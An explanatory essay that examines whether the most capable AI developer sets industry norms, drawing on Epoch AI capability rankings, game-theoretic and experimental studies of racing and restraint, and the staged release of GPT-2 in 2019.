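# How a leading AI developer shapes the norms of its industry, and the limits of that influence

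## What a capabilities leader is, and how to tell whether it set a norm

A capabilities leader in artificial intelligence (AI) is the developer with the most capable model at a given time. It does not have to be the largest company, the most cautious or the one with the most customers. Three companies have held the position since 2023: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose research division Google DeepMind makes Gemini. All three build large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer.

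Few laws govern how a company tests such a model, whom it allows to use the model, or what it tells the public about the risks, so much depends on what developers do voluntarily and what they adopt from each other. Many people believe that the leading company sets the standard and its rivals follow. Some people who worry about AI give this as a reason for building the most powerful models themselves, arguing that a company that fell behind would lose its influence. Testing the belief requires finding out who was ahead at the time, and then whether rivals changed their conduct because of what that company did. There is decent data on who was ahead, but much less on why rivals changed.

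### Who has led since GPT-4

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, is useful for ranking models only until the best of them solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI, gets round this by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark Epoch fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that links a model's place on the scale to the score one would expect from it. In its simplest form such a curve is

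expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the capability at which a model gets half marks, and a is how steeply scores climb around that point. A benchmark with a steep curve will soon be useless for ranking, since a little extra capability takes models from low scores to nearly full ones. One with a shallow curve keeps separating models over a wider range. Because all the curves share one scale, Epoch can compare two models that have no test in common, so long as other models link the tests. The units mean nothing in themselves. Epoch pinned Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and the other models fall into place around those two.

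On this scale, GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 further leaders up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Those figures are for models, but practices belong to companies, and the lead changes less often when the models are grouped by company. In Epoch AI's trend data, nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, one OpenAI model overtook another.

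| Company in the lead | From | Models | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 50 weeks |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | 28 weeks |
| Google | March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 weeks or less |
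| OpenAI | April 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 31 weeks |
| Google | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 26 weeks |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | until about September 2026 |

A capabilities leader has a model that is ahead of other models, but that model may still fall short of what is expected of a human employee. OpenAI led for roughly 86 per cent of the time between GPT-4's release and June 2026, and it retook the lead that September with GPT-6 Astra. By November the top two models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Hong tried both on real tasks from Epoch's own work and found that neither met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

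### How large the lead was

How long a model stays on top is a poor measure of how far ahead it is. GPT-4 led for a long time, and for most of that time it led by a wide margin. Before Claude 3 Opus, no rival's model in Epoch's table came within five points of it. Claude 3 Opus then scored 126.5 to GPT-4's 126.2, but the 90% intervals ran from about 122 to 129 for Claude 3 Opus and from 121 to 130 for GPT-4, so the scores can't establish which model was better. Epoch still records a change of leader because it counts any rise in the central estimate. It acknowledges that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

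The change of leader in June 2026 is even less certain. One Epoch table puts Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, but a later one puts Fable 5 ahead, 162.5 to 161.7. Epoch refits the index as it adds benchmarks and models, and each refit shifts past scores slightly, which is enough to change who led. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision that gives the index better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparison of two models, which helps readers see when an apparent lead is effectively a tie.

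A lead in points is easier to interpret when converted into time. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a gap of a little over seven weeks at that rate. Models that do not reason at length before answering, including GPT-4, improved by only 6 points a year, so a five-point lead in 2023 was worth about ten months. A company ten months ahead can hold a model back and probably keep its place, but a company only seven weeks ahead runs a real risk of losing it.

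Which developer leads also depends on what is measured. In Lee's breakdown, Astra set a record in mathematics with 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and Astra second on its own index in the same month that Epoch ranked Astra first and Fable 5.1 second. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a newsletter as thezvi, pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum setting, which is also its most expensive. At the next setting down, the top models tied at 62.

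Rankings can also miss models that the public cannot use. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro ranked first on Epoch's index while Anthropic was withholding a model named Claude Mythos, for which Epoch's table has no score. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, drew on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and judged GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, if slightly worse. A developer that withholds its best model can therefore lose its place in the rankings. The problem remained in November, when thezvi noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic was already using a newer model internally than the one it was releasing.

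For 2023, then, "the capabilities leader" safely means OpenAI. For much of 2026, it is safer to say that OpenAI and Anthropic shared the lead, and which of them ranked higher depended on the test.

### What counts as a norm

A norm is a practice that developers expect of one another and are criticized for not following, whether or not a law requires it. Many practices that AI companies share are not norms in this sense. For example, OpenAI sold GPT-5 alongside a "mini" and a "nano" version, and Google sells Gemini as Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. If either company stopped offering its models in several sizes, some customers would complain, but nobody would accuse it of irresponsibility.

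Publishing a safety report with a new model is a better candidate for a norm. In July 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Muse Spark 1.1. Transformer's newsletter issue *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* counted Meta among companies "not normally known for good AI safety practices" and called the release a pleasant surprise, because its evaluation report came close to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who judges one company's report against two others' already assumes that a serious developer publishes one, and would presumably have objected if Meta had published nothing.

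The same issue has an example of a law, California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model. The issue reported that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might have violated SB 53 with a release in the same week. A company that ignores the law faces a civil penalty even if all its rivals approve.

A company's promise binds only that company, so it is not yet an industry norm. In late 2026, OpenAI announced that it would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee. *AI #197*, by thezvi, cautiously describes this as "at least some form of" such access. The practice would become a norm if other developers came to face awkward questions for not having embedded evaluators. A company can also ask for a norm directly. *AI #196*, also by thezvi, reports that in November 2026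 OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over the years (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). OpenAI also called on other developers to publish theirs, though so far this is only an invitation.

### Three routes from one company to the rest

In an interview Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Holden Karnofsky set out how a leading AI company might reduce risks from models other than its own. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, who co-founded the company, and through her has a big financial stake in its success. He brought up his job and marriage himself in the interview and said he was not exactly a neutral party. His account is best read as an insider's statement of what the strategy is meant to achieve.

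One route is to invent safeguards practical enough that a company can adopt them and stay competitive. A safeguard's "safety tax", as people in the field call it, is the money, speed or performance a company gives up to use it. Karnofsky thinks a careful developer can get large benefits for a very small tax, and that rivals will then be more likely to adopt the measure and will feel some pressure to. Another route is what he and others call a race to the top. If a reputation for responsibility brings a company recruits or other advantages, its rivals have to compete on responsibility too, and may think of measures that it never did. The remaining route is to inform the world. A developer can study how people use its models and how the models behave, in tests and in ordinary use, and publish what it finds, which can do good even if no competitor changes anything.

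Each way a leader influences its industry leaves different evidence. If the leader makes safeguards easy to adopt, rivals should adopt the same ones. If it starts a race to the top, rivals could respond with quite different measures, so anyone who looks only for copies will miss the effect. If it shares information, the main effect may be on governments and the public, and developers may not adopt any norm as a result.

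They also depend on a lead to different degrees. A cheap safeguard is just as cheap if the company in fourth place designed it. The leader adds proof that a company can use it and still win, and that proof is weaker when the leader is tied with another company. Karnofsky's wording is also looser than "the capabilities leader". He says a company is much better placed to do these things with "the most powerful and/or most popular models", and the most popular model may not belong to the company with the most powerful one.

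His main analogy comes from farm animals. Open Philanthropy funded advocates who asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, and once a few had agreed, the pledges spread quickly. He estimates adherence at about half, maybe more. The case supports his point that companies will adopt a measure that costs them little. It is weak evidence for a leader's influence, because the advocates were pressing each company directly, and by his own account ten protesters at the door could be enough to persuade one. A firm that signed after its competitor may have been following the competitor, or the advocates may have approached it next.

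### Telling influence from coincidence

The same difficulty arises whenever one AI developer adopts a practice after another does. The order of events is consistent with imitation, but usually with other explanations too. Four questions help distinguish between them.

1. Did the practice exist earlier elsewhere, for instance at another developer or in another industry?
2. Did rivals cite the leader, or visibly copy it?
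3. Was another cause present, such as an incident, a law or public pressure?
4. Did rivals adopt the substance of the practice, or only its form?

Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 is a fair test of whether a leader set a norm. Safety reports were well established by July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both been publishing them for years, so if Meta was imitating someone, it is unclear whom. Transformer compared Meta's report with theirs, but that does not show that Meta used either company as a model. Meta also had a legal reason to publish, because SB 53 required a report of some kind. But Meta had tested for dangerous uses in chemistry and biology, and the result was comparable to the best. The law can explain why the report exists better than it can explain its quality. The example of the companies ahead of Meta may have influenced that quality, though nothing here proves it.

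Some of these answers are stronger evidence than others. A rival's open acknowledgement is strong evidence of influence, but silence is only weak evidence against it, because companies have little reason to credit a competitor. A law or scandal doesn't rule out the leader's influence, since legislators or critics may have had the leader's practice in mind when they made their demands. The form and substance of a practice often diverge over time, and sometimes one part of a practice spreads further than another. By April 2026, OpenAI and other developers were letting government institutes test models before release, but Transformer observed that no company had any obligation to listen to what the testers found.

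The first company to adopt a practice is often not the one with the best model. Anthropic began its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, in 2023, when its flagship Claude 2 was nearly seven points below GPT-4. As a rough check, if a lead were what made practices spread, most of the industry's norms since 2023 should trace back to OpenAI, and some plainly do not. A lead may still help a practice spread after another company starts it, but anyone who claims this has to show it for the specific practice, with dates, and account for other causes.

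## Why rivals copy a leader's restraint or take advantage of it

When the leading developer holds a model back or spends weeks on tests that no law requires, its rivals can do the same or use the time to catch up. Economists and AI researchers have studied this choice with mathematical models, laboratory experiments and computer simulations. Almost none of that work is based on direct observation of AI companies. It is most useful for working out which practices could plausibly spread between companies, and what would have to change before other practices could spread.

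### One rival's decision

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to adopt a practice that the leader has just adopted. Doing so brings it some benefit, b, such as a better reputation, easier recruitment or less risk of a lawsuit. It also has a direct cost, c, in money and staff time. Finally, the rival gives up whatever it could have gained by carrying on as before while the leader held back, for instance by signing up customers who didn't want to wait. Call that s. The rival copies the leader if

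b ≥ c + s

In one invented case, a safety report brings the rival a benefit of 2 and costs 1 to write. Publishing a report does not slow the leader down, so the rival has nothing to exploit and s is 0. Since 2 is more than 1, the rival publishes a report too.

Now suppose the leader delays a launch by three months to run more tests. Matching the delay would bring the rival a benefit of 4, twice what it got for the report. But the extra testing and lost revenue would cost it 5, and it would give up customers worth 6 that it could win from the leader in those three months. The total of 11 exceeds the benefit by 7, so the rival launches. It would launch even if there were no customers to win, because 5 is still more than 4. Praise alone is unlikely to make up the difference of 7, but a fine of that size for launching early would be just enough.

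The condition also helps explain dilution, where a company adopts the name or form of a practice with weaker content. If outsiders can't tell a thorough report from a thin one, a company that publishes a thin one gets nearly the same b for a much smaller c. A rival that would never have adopted the full practice may then adopt the weaker version, and the practice looks more widespread than it is.

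A leader that delays for longer than its lead falls behind. With the seven-week lead of September 2026, a company that waited three months would end up about six weeks behind a rival that kept going. So if rivals take notice of a company because it is ahead, it can keep their attention only if its delay is shorter than its lead.

### Why adoption stalls

The benefit of adopting a practice usually depends on how many others have adopted it. Nobody asks a company why it doesn't publish safety reports when only one of its four rivals does, but people do ask when all four publish them. Suppose, for simplicity, that each earlier adopter adds 1 to the benefit and nothing else adds to it. A firm whose costs (c + s) total 2 will then wait until two others have adopted the practice.

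Five firms might need 0, 1, 2, 4 and 4 earlier adopters before they adopt a practice themselves. The firm that needs none adopts first, followed by the firm that needs one and then the firm that needs two. Adoption stops at three firms because the remaining two each need four earlier adopters, so each would adopt only if the other did so first.

If one of those two firms needed only three earlier adopters, it would become the fourth, the last firm would follow, and all five would have the practice. The leader and the two firms that followed it did the same thing in both versions. The only difference was one unit of cost at one of the last two firms. Someone who looked only at the results would probably call the leader influential in one case and ineffective in the other.

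This is a good reason to work on cheaper safeguards. It also fits the spread of cage-free egg pledges, which Karnofsky described to Wiblin as a "domino effect".

A delay is less likely to spread this way. Each company that waits leaves more customers for any company that doesn't, so s rises with the number of adopters, as b does. If s rises faster than b, each new adopter makes the next one less likely. The spread of safety reports therefore doesn't show that delays would also spread if a leader went first.

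### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what happens when cutting safety helps a team win. In their model several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Then

score = capability − safety

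and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If it does not, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins. At e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being just as bad as a disaster.

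Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team, and enmity is 1. If the leader sets its safety at 0.5, the next team can win by setting its own just below 0.2. That gives the next team almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing and getting nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3. The next team could then win only by dropping safety altogether and causing a certain disaster, so it has no reason to try. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

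In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a bigger lead or lower enmity lets it be more careful. With enmity at 0.5, the same leader could have kept its safety at 0.6.

The table gives the overall chance of disaster that follows from their formulas when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
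|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity raises the risk in every column, because it makes winning more valuable. More teams also raise the risk when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team in a crowded race is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose from making its own AI riskier. Information about capabilities can also raise the risk. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a moderate level of safety, while a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

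There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. When enmity and the importance of capability are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

AI companies can read each other's benchmark scores, so they are closer to the model's case in which teams know each other's capabilities than to the case in which they don't. In that case, the leader takes the most risk when its lead is small, as leads are in 2026. But the model is a race for a single prize. It leaves out customers, regulators and reputations, and one team cannot adopt another's safeguard. It therefore shows how competitive pressure can erode restraint, but not whether rivals would follow a good example, because Armstrong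 and colleagues gave the teams no way to benefit from doing so.

### When others do less because the leader does more

Rivals can also cancel out part of a leader's effort without any wish to beat it. Environmental economists studied this problem early. In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) modeled what happens when one country cuts its pollution by more than its own interests require. Each country in the model keeps cutting until the next unit of reduction costs it as much as that unit is worth to it. Further reductions are worth less as the total grows, so when one country cuts more, the others cut a little less.

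Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, give figures for a laboratory version of this problem with five countries. If all five are selfish, one country cuts emissions by 30 units and the other four by 47 each, for a total of 218. If the first country cares more about the environment and cuts by 40, the others drop to 46 each and the total rises to 224, so the leader's ten extra units add only six overall. The best total for the group was around 400, so the leader's extra effort closed very little of the gap.

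Hoel also found that unilateral cuts can backfire if negotiations follow. In Sturm and Weimann's summary, the country that has already cut has a weaker bargaining position, and the final agreement reduces pollution by less than it otherwise would have.

How far this offset carries over to AI depends on the practice, and it should be larger for shared research than for testing. If a leader publishes a good defence against people who use AI to build weapons, other developers might well spend less on inventing their own. But when a leader tests its own model, it learns very little about a competitor's model, so the competitor still has as much reason to test as before.

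The benefits of shared research may outweigh the offset, though. In *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers*, Golombek and Hoel studied the case where a country's emission cuts lead it to develop cleaner technology that other countries can adopt. It is then no longer obvious that the others will pollute more in response. This is close to Karnofsky's argument for inventing cheap safeguards. A leader that gives its rivals a cheaper safeguard lowers c for all of them, which restraint alone does not do.

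### Restraint as a costly signal

The leader often knows more than its rivals about how dangerous the technology is, because it has the most capable model and has seen what that model does. But it might exaggerate a danger to advertise how powerful its model is, or to persuade competitors to slow down while it carries on.

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, studied a team in which only one member, the leader, knows how much the team's work will pay off. If she merely tells the others that it is worth working hard, they have no reason to believe her, since she would like them to work hard in any case. But if she goes first and they can see how much effort she puts in, her effort is evidence, because she would not work that hard unless she expected it to pay off. The others then follow voluntarily. The team can even end up better off than if everyone had known the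 payoff from the start, because wanting to convince the others makes the leader work harder.

By the same reasoning, a developer that gives up months of revenue because of a test result is more believable than one that expresses worry in a blog post. In Hoel's model, other countries do less when one country does more, but they might do more if they took its effort as a sign that the damage was worse than they had thought.

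One reason a delayed launch can fail as a signal of caution in AI is that rivals can explain the delay in other ways. The model may be too expensive to serve, have bugs, or be worse than the company hoped. A company that delays for commercial reasons gives up nothing extra by calling the delay caution, and a rival that suspects this will learn nothing from the claim. Publishing the test results alongside the delay would help.

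The other, more basic reason is that a competitor can fully believe the leader's warning and still launch if it doesn't mind the risk. Hermalin's followers, by contrast, share in the team's results, so news that effort pays off gives them a reason to make an effort.

### What followers did in an experiment

Sturm and Weimann tested leadership with 120 economics students in 24 groups of five. Each group played the pollution game ten times for real money. In half of the groups, all five players chose at once. In the other half, one player chose first, and the other four saw that choice before making their own. The researchers also varied whether the first country got an extra benefit from lower pollution, which gave four versions of the game with six groups in each.

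In the early rounds, most of the students who went first chose cuts close to what was best for the whole group. If everyone had been selfish and had calculated perfectly, going first would have made matters worse, because the leader would have cut its pollution by only 18 units instead of 30 in the basic version and let the others make up part of the difference.

Few followers cooperated in return, and most took advantage of both the leader and the few who did. If all five had cooperated, each would have earned at least about 50% more than in the selfish outcome. A follower who then acted selfishly while the others cooperated could have gained only another 16 to 19%.

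Some features of the experiment probably made followers more selfish. Before playing, every student attended a lesson that explained the selfish solution and the incentive to break ranks, and a program on their screens calculated the most profitable response. The researchers did this to give the theory a fair test, and acknowledged that it could be seen as influencing the players. The game was also anonymous, with no customers or journalists to notice who had followed the leader, so the term b in the copying condition was close to zero.

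In an earlier experiment by van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000), which Sturm and Weimann describe, the leader did significantly influence the other players, but not enough to benefit from leading. Together, the two experiments suggest that example alone has a weak effect and that the leader usually ends up worse off for setting it. The leaders had no special ability and simply moved first, so the results don't show whether a more capable leader would have done better.

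### One well-connected company among many

Simulations by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, give more reason for hope, at least on first reading. Some of the simulated developers always follow safety precautions, which costs them 1 unit per round, while the others never do and so work faster. Each round, developers earn income from the products they have so far, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. An unsafe developer may lose everything in a disaster, and customers may discover that it is unsafe and refuse its products.

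After each round, a randomly chosen developer compares itself with a neighbour and may switch to that neighbour's strategy. The developer is more likely to switch if the neighbour is earning more. Practices therefore spread when they appear profitable, which is a reasonable first approximation of how companies behave.

The problem arises in short races with intermediate risk, where unsafe development spreads even though it is worse for the group. When skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off with safe development if the chance of disaster is above about 33%, but safe development doesn't reliably spread on its own until that chance reaches about 78%.

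Cimpeanu and colleagues found a different result when they ran the race on networks of 1,000 developers, most with only a few links and a small number with very many. Unsafe development became much less common in the problem range. The best-connected developers tended to become safe, and others copied them.

The researchers then set some of the best-connected developers to stay safe whatever happened. In short races, a small number of these developers moved many others toward safety, though some pressure to cut corners remained. In very long races, just one of them, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to convert everyone if it had the most links. This happened even when the risk was low and the group would have gained from moving faster, so a leader's example can also spread too much caution.

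This result depends on the shape of the network, so it is weaker evidence for a leading company's influence than it may seem. When every developer competed with every other, making 10% of them permanently safe had very little effect on the rest. The benefit also mostly disappeared when the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, because the hubs then looked less successful. The few companies at the frontier of AI nearly all compete with each other directly, which is closer to the case where permanently safe developers had very little effect. The hopeful result may fit the wider industry better, where hundreds of smaller firms deal with a few large suppliers.

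The number of others a developer was connected to also mattered in the simulation, while its technical ability played no part. If the result carries over to the real industry at all, it supports being the company that everyone deals with, which may not be the one with the best model.

### Do the rivals want to slow down?

So far we have assumed that we know what the rivals want. People disagree about that, and much of the case for or against a leader's restraint depends on the answer.

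Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can push companies to invest less in safety than the companies themselves would like. Every company would be better off if they all took more care, but each expects to lose out if it does so alone.

An invented example shows how their reasoning works. The numbers are what one company gets, depending on what it and a rival do.

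| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability a company assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is the better choice if p is more than two thirds. A company that trusts its rival less than that will race, even though both companies would prefer that they both hold back.

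If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is better whatever the rival does, and no amount of trust in the rival makes restraint the better choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make companies more likely to cooperate: greater trust between them, larger gains when both hold back, smaller losses from holding back alone, smaller gains from racing alone, and a worse expected result if both race. They add that close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small advantage is then enough to win. Repeated dealings make it easier, because a company that stops cooperating can expect others to respond later. They also acknowledge that their analysis assumes an advantage to being first. In many industries latecomers do better, and if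 that turned out to be true of AI, companies would have less reason to race.

Karnofsky thinks this picture is wrong about AI. He told Wiblin that too many of the people building it don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and some may accept a chance of catastrophe for a chance at the most successful business of all time. He expects that if Anthropic announced a slowdown, its rivals would think "This is awesome!" and find it easier to recruit. In the table, such a company would score the outcome where both race higher than the one where both hold back, so an agreement to hold back would not help it.

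Karnofsky also argues from this that working at an AI company is morally different from littering. In his view, littering is wrong because things would go better if everyone who thought like you stopped doing it. But if everyone who shares his worries about AI stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly, since other people would take over most of the money and much of the talent. When Wiblin asked whether the remaining companies might relax a little with one fewer competitor, Karnofsky thought that most of any slowdown would come from the loss of the people who had left. A model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that the remaining companies would respond more than he expects. If the teams are at full enmity, nobody's capability is known and μ is 2, going from five teams to four cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 50%, because each remaining team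 chooses to be safer.

His argument justifies what his employer is doing, which is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake. It also fits a little awkwardly with his hope for a race to the top, in which a reputation for responsibility helps a company recruit, because he argues here that caution drives staff to competitors. Both can be true if people want to work at a responsible company that is also at the frontier. But then restraint helps recruitment less once it makes the company fall behind, so this benefit can't justify a long delay.

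If a leader paused and its rivals sped up, that would fit both Karnofsky's view and the view that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where players take advantage of a rival's restraint. Telling the two views apart requires evidence of what companies do when holding back would no longer put them at a disadvantage.

The cleanest test of a company's motives would be an offer to slow down if every serious competitor does too, with inspections good enough to catch cheats. A company that races only out of fear should accept, because the offer removes the reason for its fear. A company that wants to race should refuse or find endless faults with the terms. The public calls to slow down in 2026 are at best a start on this, because a company gives up little by making one. Escape clauses, which let a developer relax its commitments if rivals don't match them, are also ambiguous, because a company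 would write one whether it sincerely wants everyone to hold back or never intends to hold back itself.

Lobbying also offers evidence of whether a company wants to slow down. A company that wishes it could slow down has good reason to support a law that binds all of its competitors equally, while one that prefers to race has good reason to oppose it. But a large company may also favour strict rules because its smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Internal documents would be better evidence. They would support Askell and colleagues if they showed that staff wanted another month of testing and gave it up because of a competitor's launch date, and Karnofsky if they showed that nobody wanted the month in the first place.

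If Karnofsky is right, careful companies that hold back in the hope that others will join them hand the lead to the least careful. But if companies believe him and he is wrong, none of them will make the offer that could have worked. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

Both sides may also be right about different companies. In that case, how long the willing companies can wait depends largely on how far behind the unwilling ones are. Suppose three developers would all slow down together, and the nearest company that refuses is five months behind them. The three can agree to wait for up to five months without being overtaken by that company, even if each is only a few weeks ahead of the next. If the company that refuses is only seven weeks behind, they can wait for up to seven weeks.

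## Release: withholding and staging access to a model

A developer that holds a model back gains only the time until somebody else publishes a similar one. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in stages over nine months. Many researchers objected, and two recent graduates published their own version before OpenAI had finished. Yet in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reserved a powerful model, or its most dangerous abilities, for a limited group of users.

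### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web, and the model could continue an opening sentence for a page or more. OpenAI estimated in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that only about half of the model's attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable, and noted that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

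The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and said that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

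In May OpenAI set out the plan in two parts. Under staged release, it would publish larger versions one at a time and look for harm between releases. Under partnership-based sharing, it would give chosen researchers early access to the large versions to study them.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
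| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

(OpenAI first gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later corrected them, so older accounts use those numbers.)

By August four research organisations were studying the models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon bias, and the University of Texas at Austin detection. In the Cornell research, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped pick the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said results like this made it more cautious.

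OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model three months later anyway. The full model scored 6.91 on Cornell's ten-point credibility scale, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so OpenAI reasoned that releasing it added little risk. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse. The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI pointed out that determined people could build such a model without its help.

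### Why staging depends on everyone else

Each stage of a staged release protects the public only while no comparable model is available elsewhere. Suppose six groups could publish one, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so before the next stage. The chance that none does is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With 20 such groups, it falls to 12%. A developer can therefore persuade nearly every group to wait and still fail, because a single group can make a comparable model public.

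OpenAI knew from the start that other researchers could reproduce its work. It expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and give others time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found those talks hard to arrange because they involved secrets about unreleased systems and it was often unclear whom to contact.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model the size of OpenAI's full GPT-2 and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI and others he decided not to, mainly because he did not want to set an example of ignoring another developer's safety concerns. His model also turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. The episode shows that persuasion could work on someone with no commercial stake, though the weakness of his model made it easier for him to agree.

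In its six-month review, published on 20 August, OpenAI called coordination "difficult, but possible" and noted that nobody had yet publicly released a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two days later, Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released one. They put the computing cost at about $50,000. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to fight machine-written text.

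Withholding a finished model is less effective when the instructions for making one are public. Cohen and Gokaslan had adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover's developers had held back their own largest version, but their published code made the copy cheaper to build.

Other developers released larger models in the autumn. OpenAI acknowledged this in November and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. During the final 11 weeks of the delay, withholding the model no longer prevented anyone from getting one of that size.

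### What other developers did in 2019

Several developers did hold models back, which suggests the experiment was not the plain failure that the replication makes it seem. OpenAI said that teams at Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, and at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington had explicitly adopted similar approaches. That is good evidence of influence, though OpenAI was reporting on its own success.

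The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, which it described as equal in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. It treated the size of models others had already published as a safe limit. Such a limit rises whenever any developer publishes a larger model, so one developer's release allows all the others to release larger models too.

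OpenAI used similar reasoning itself. When it released the second version in May, one of its reasons was that many others could already train a model of that quality. So its schedule depended partly on what competitors could do and partly on what its partners had learned about harm.

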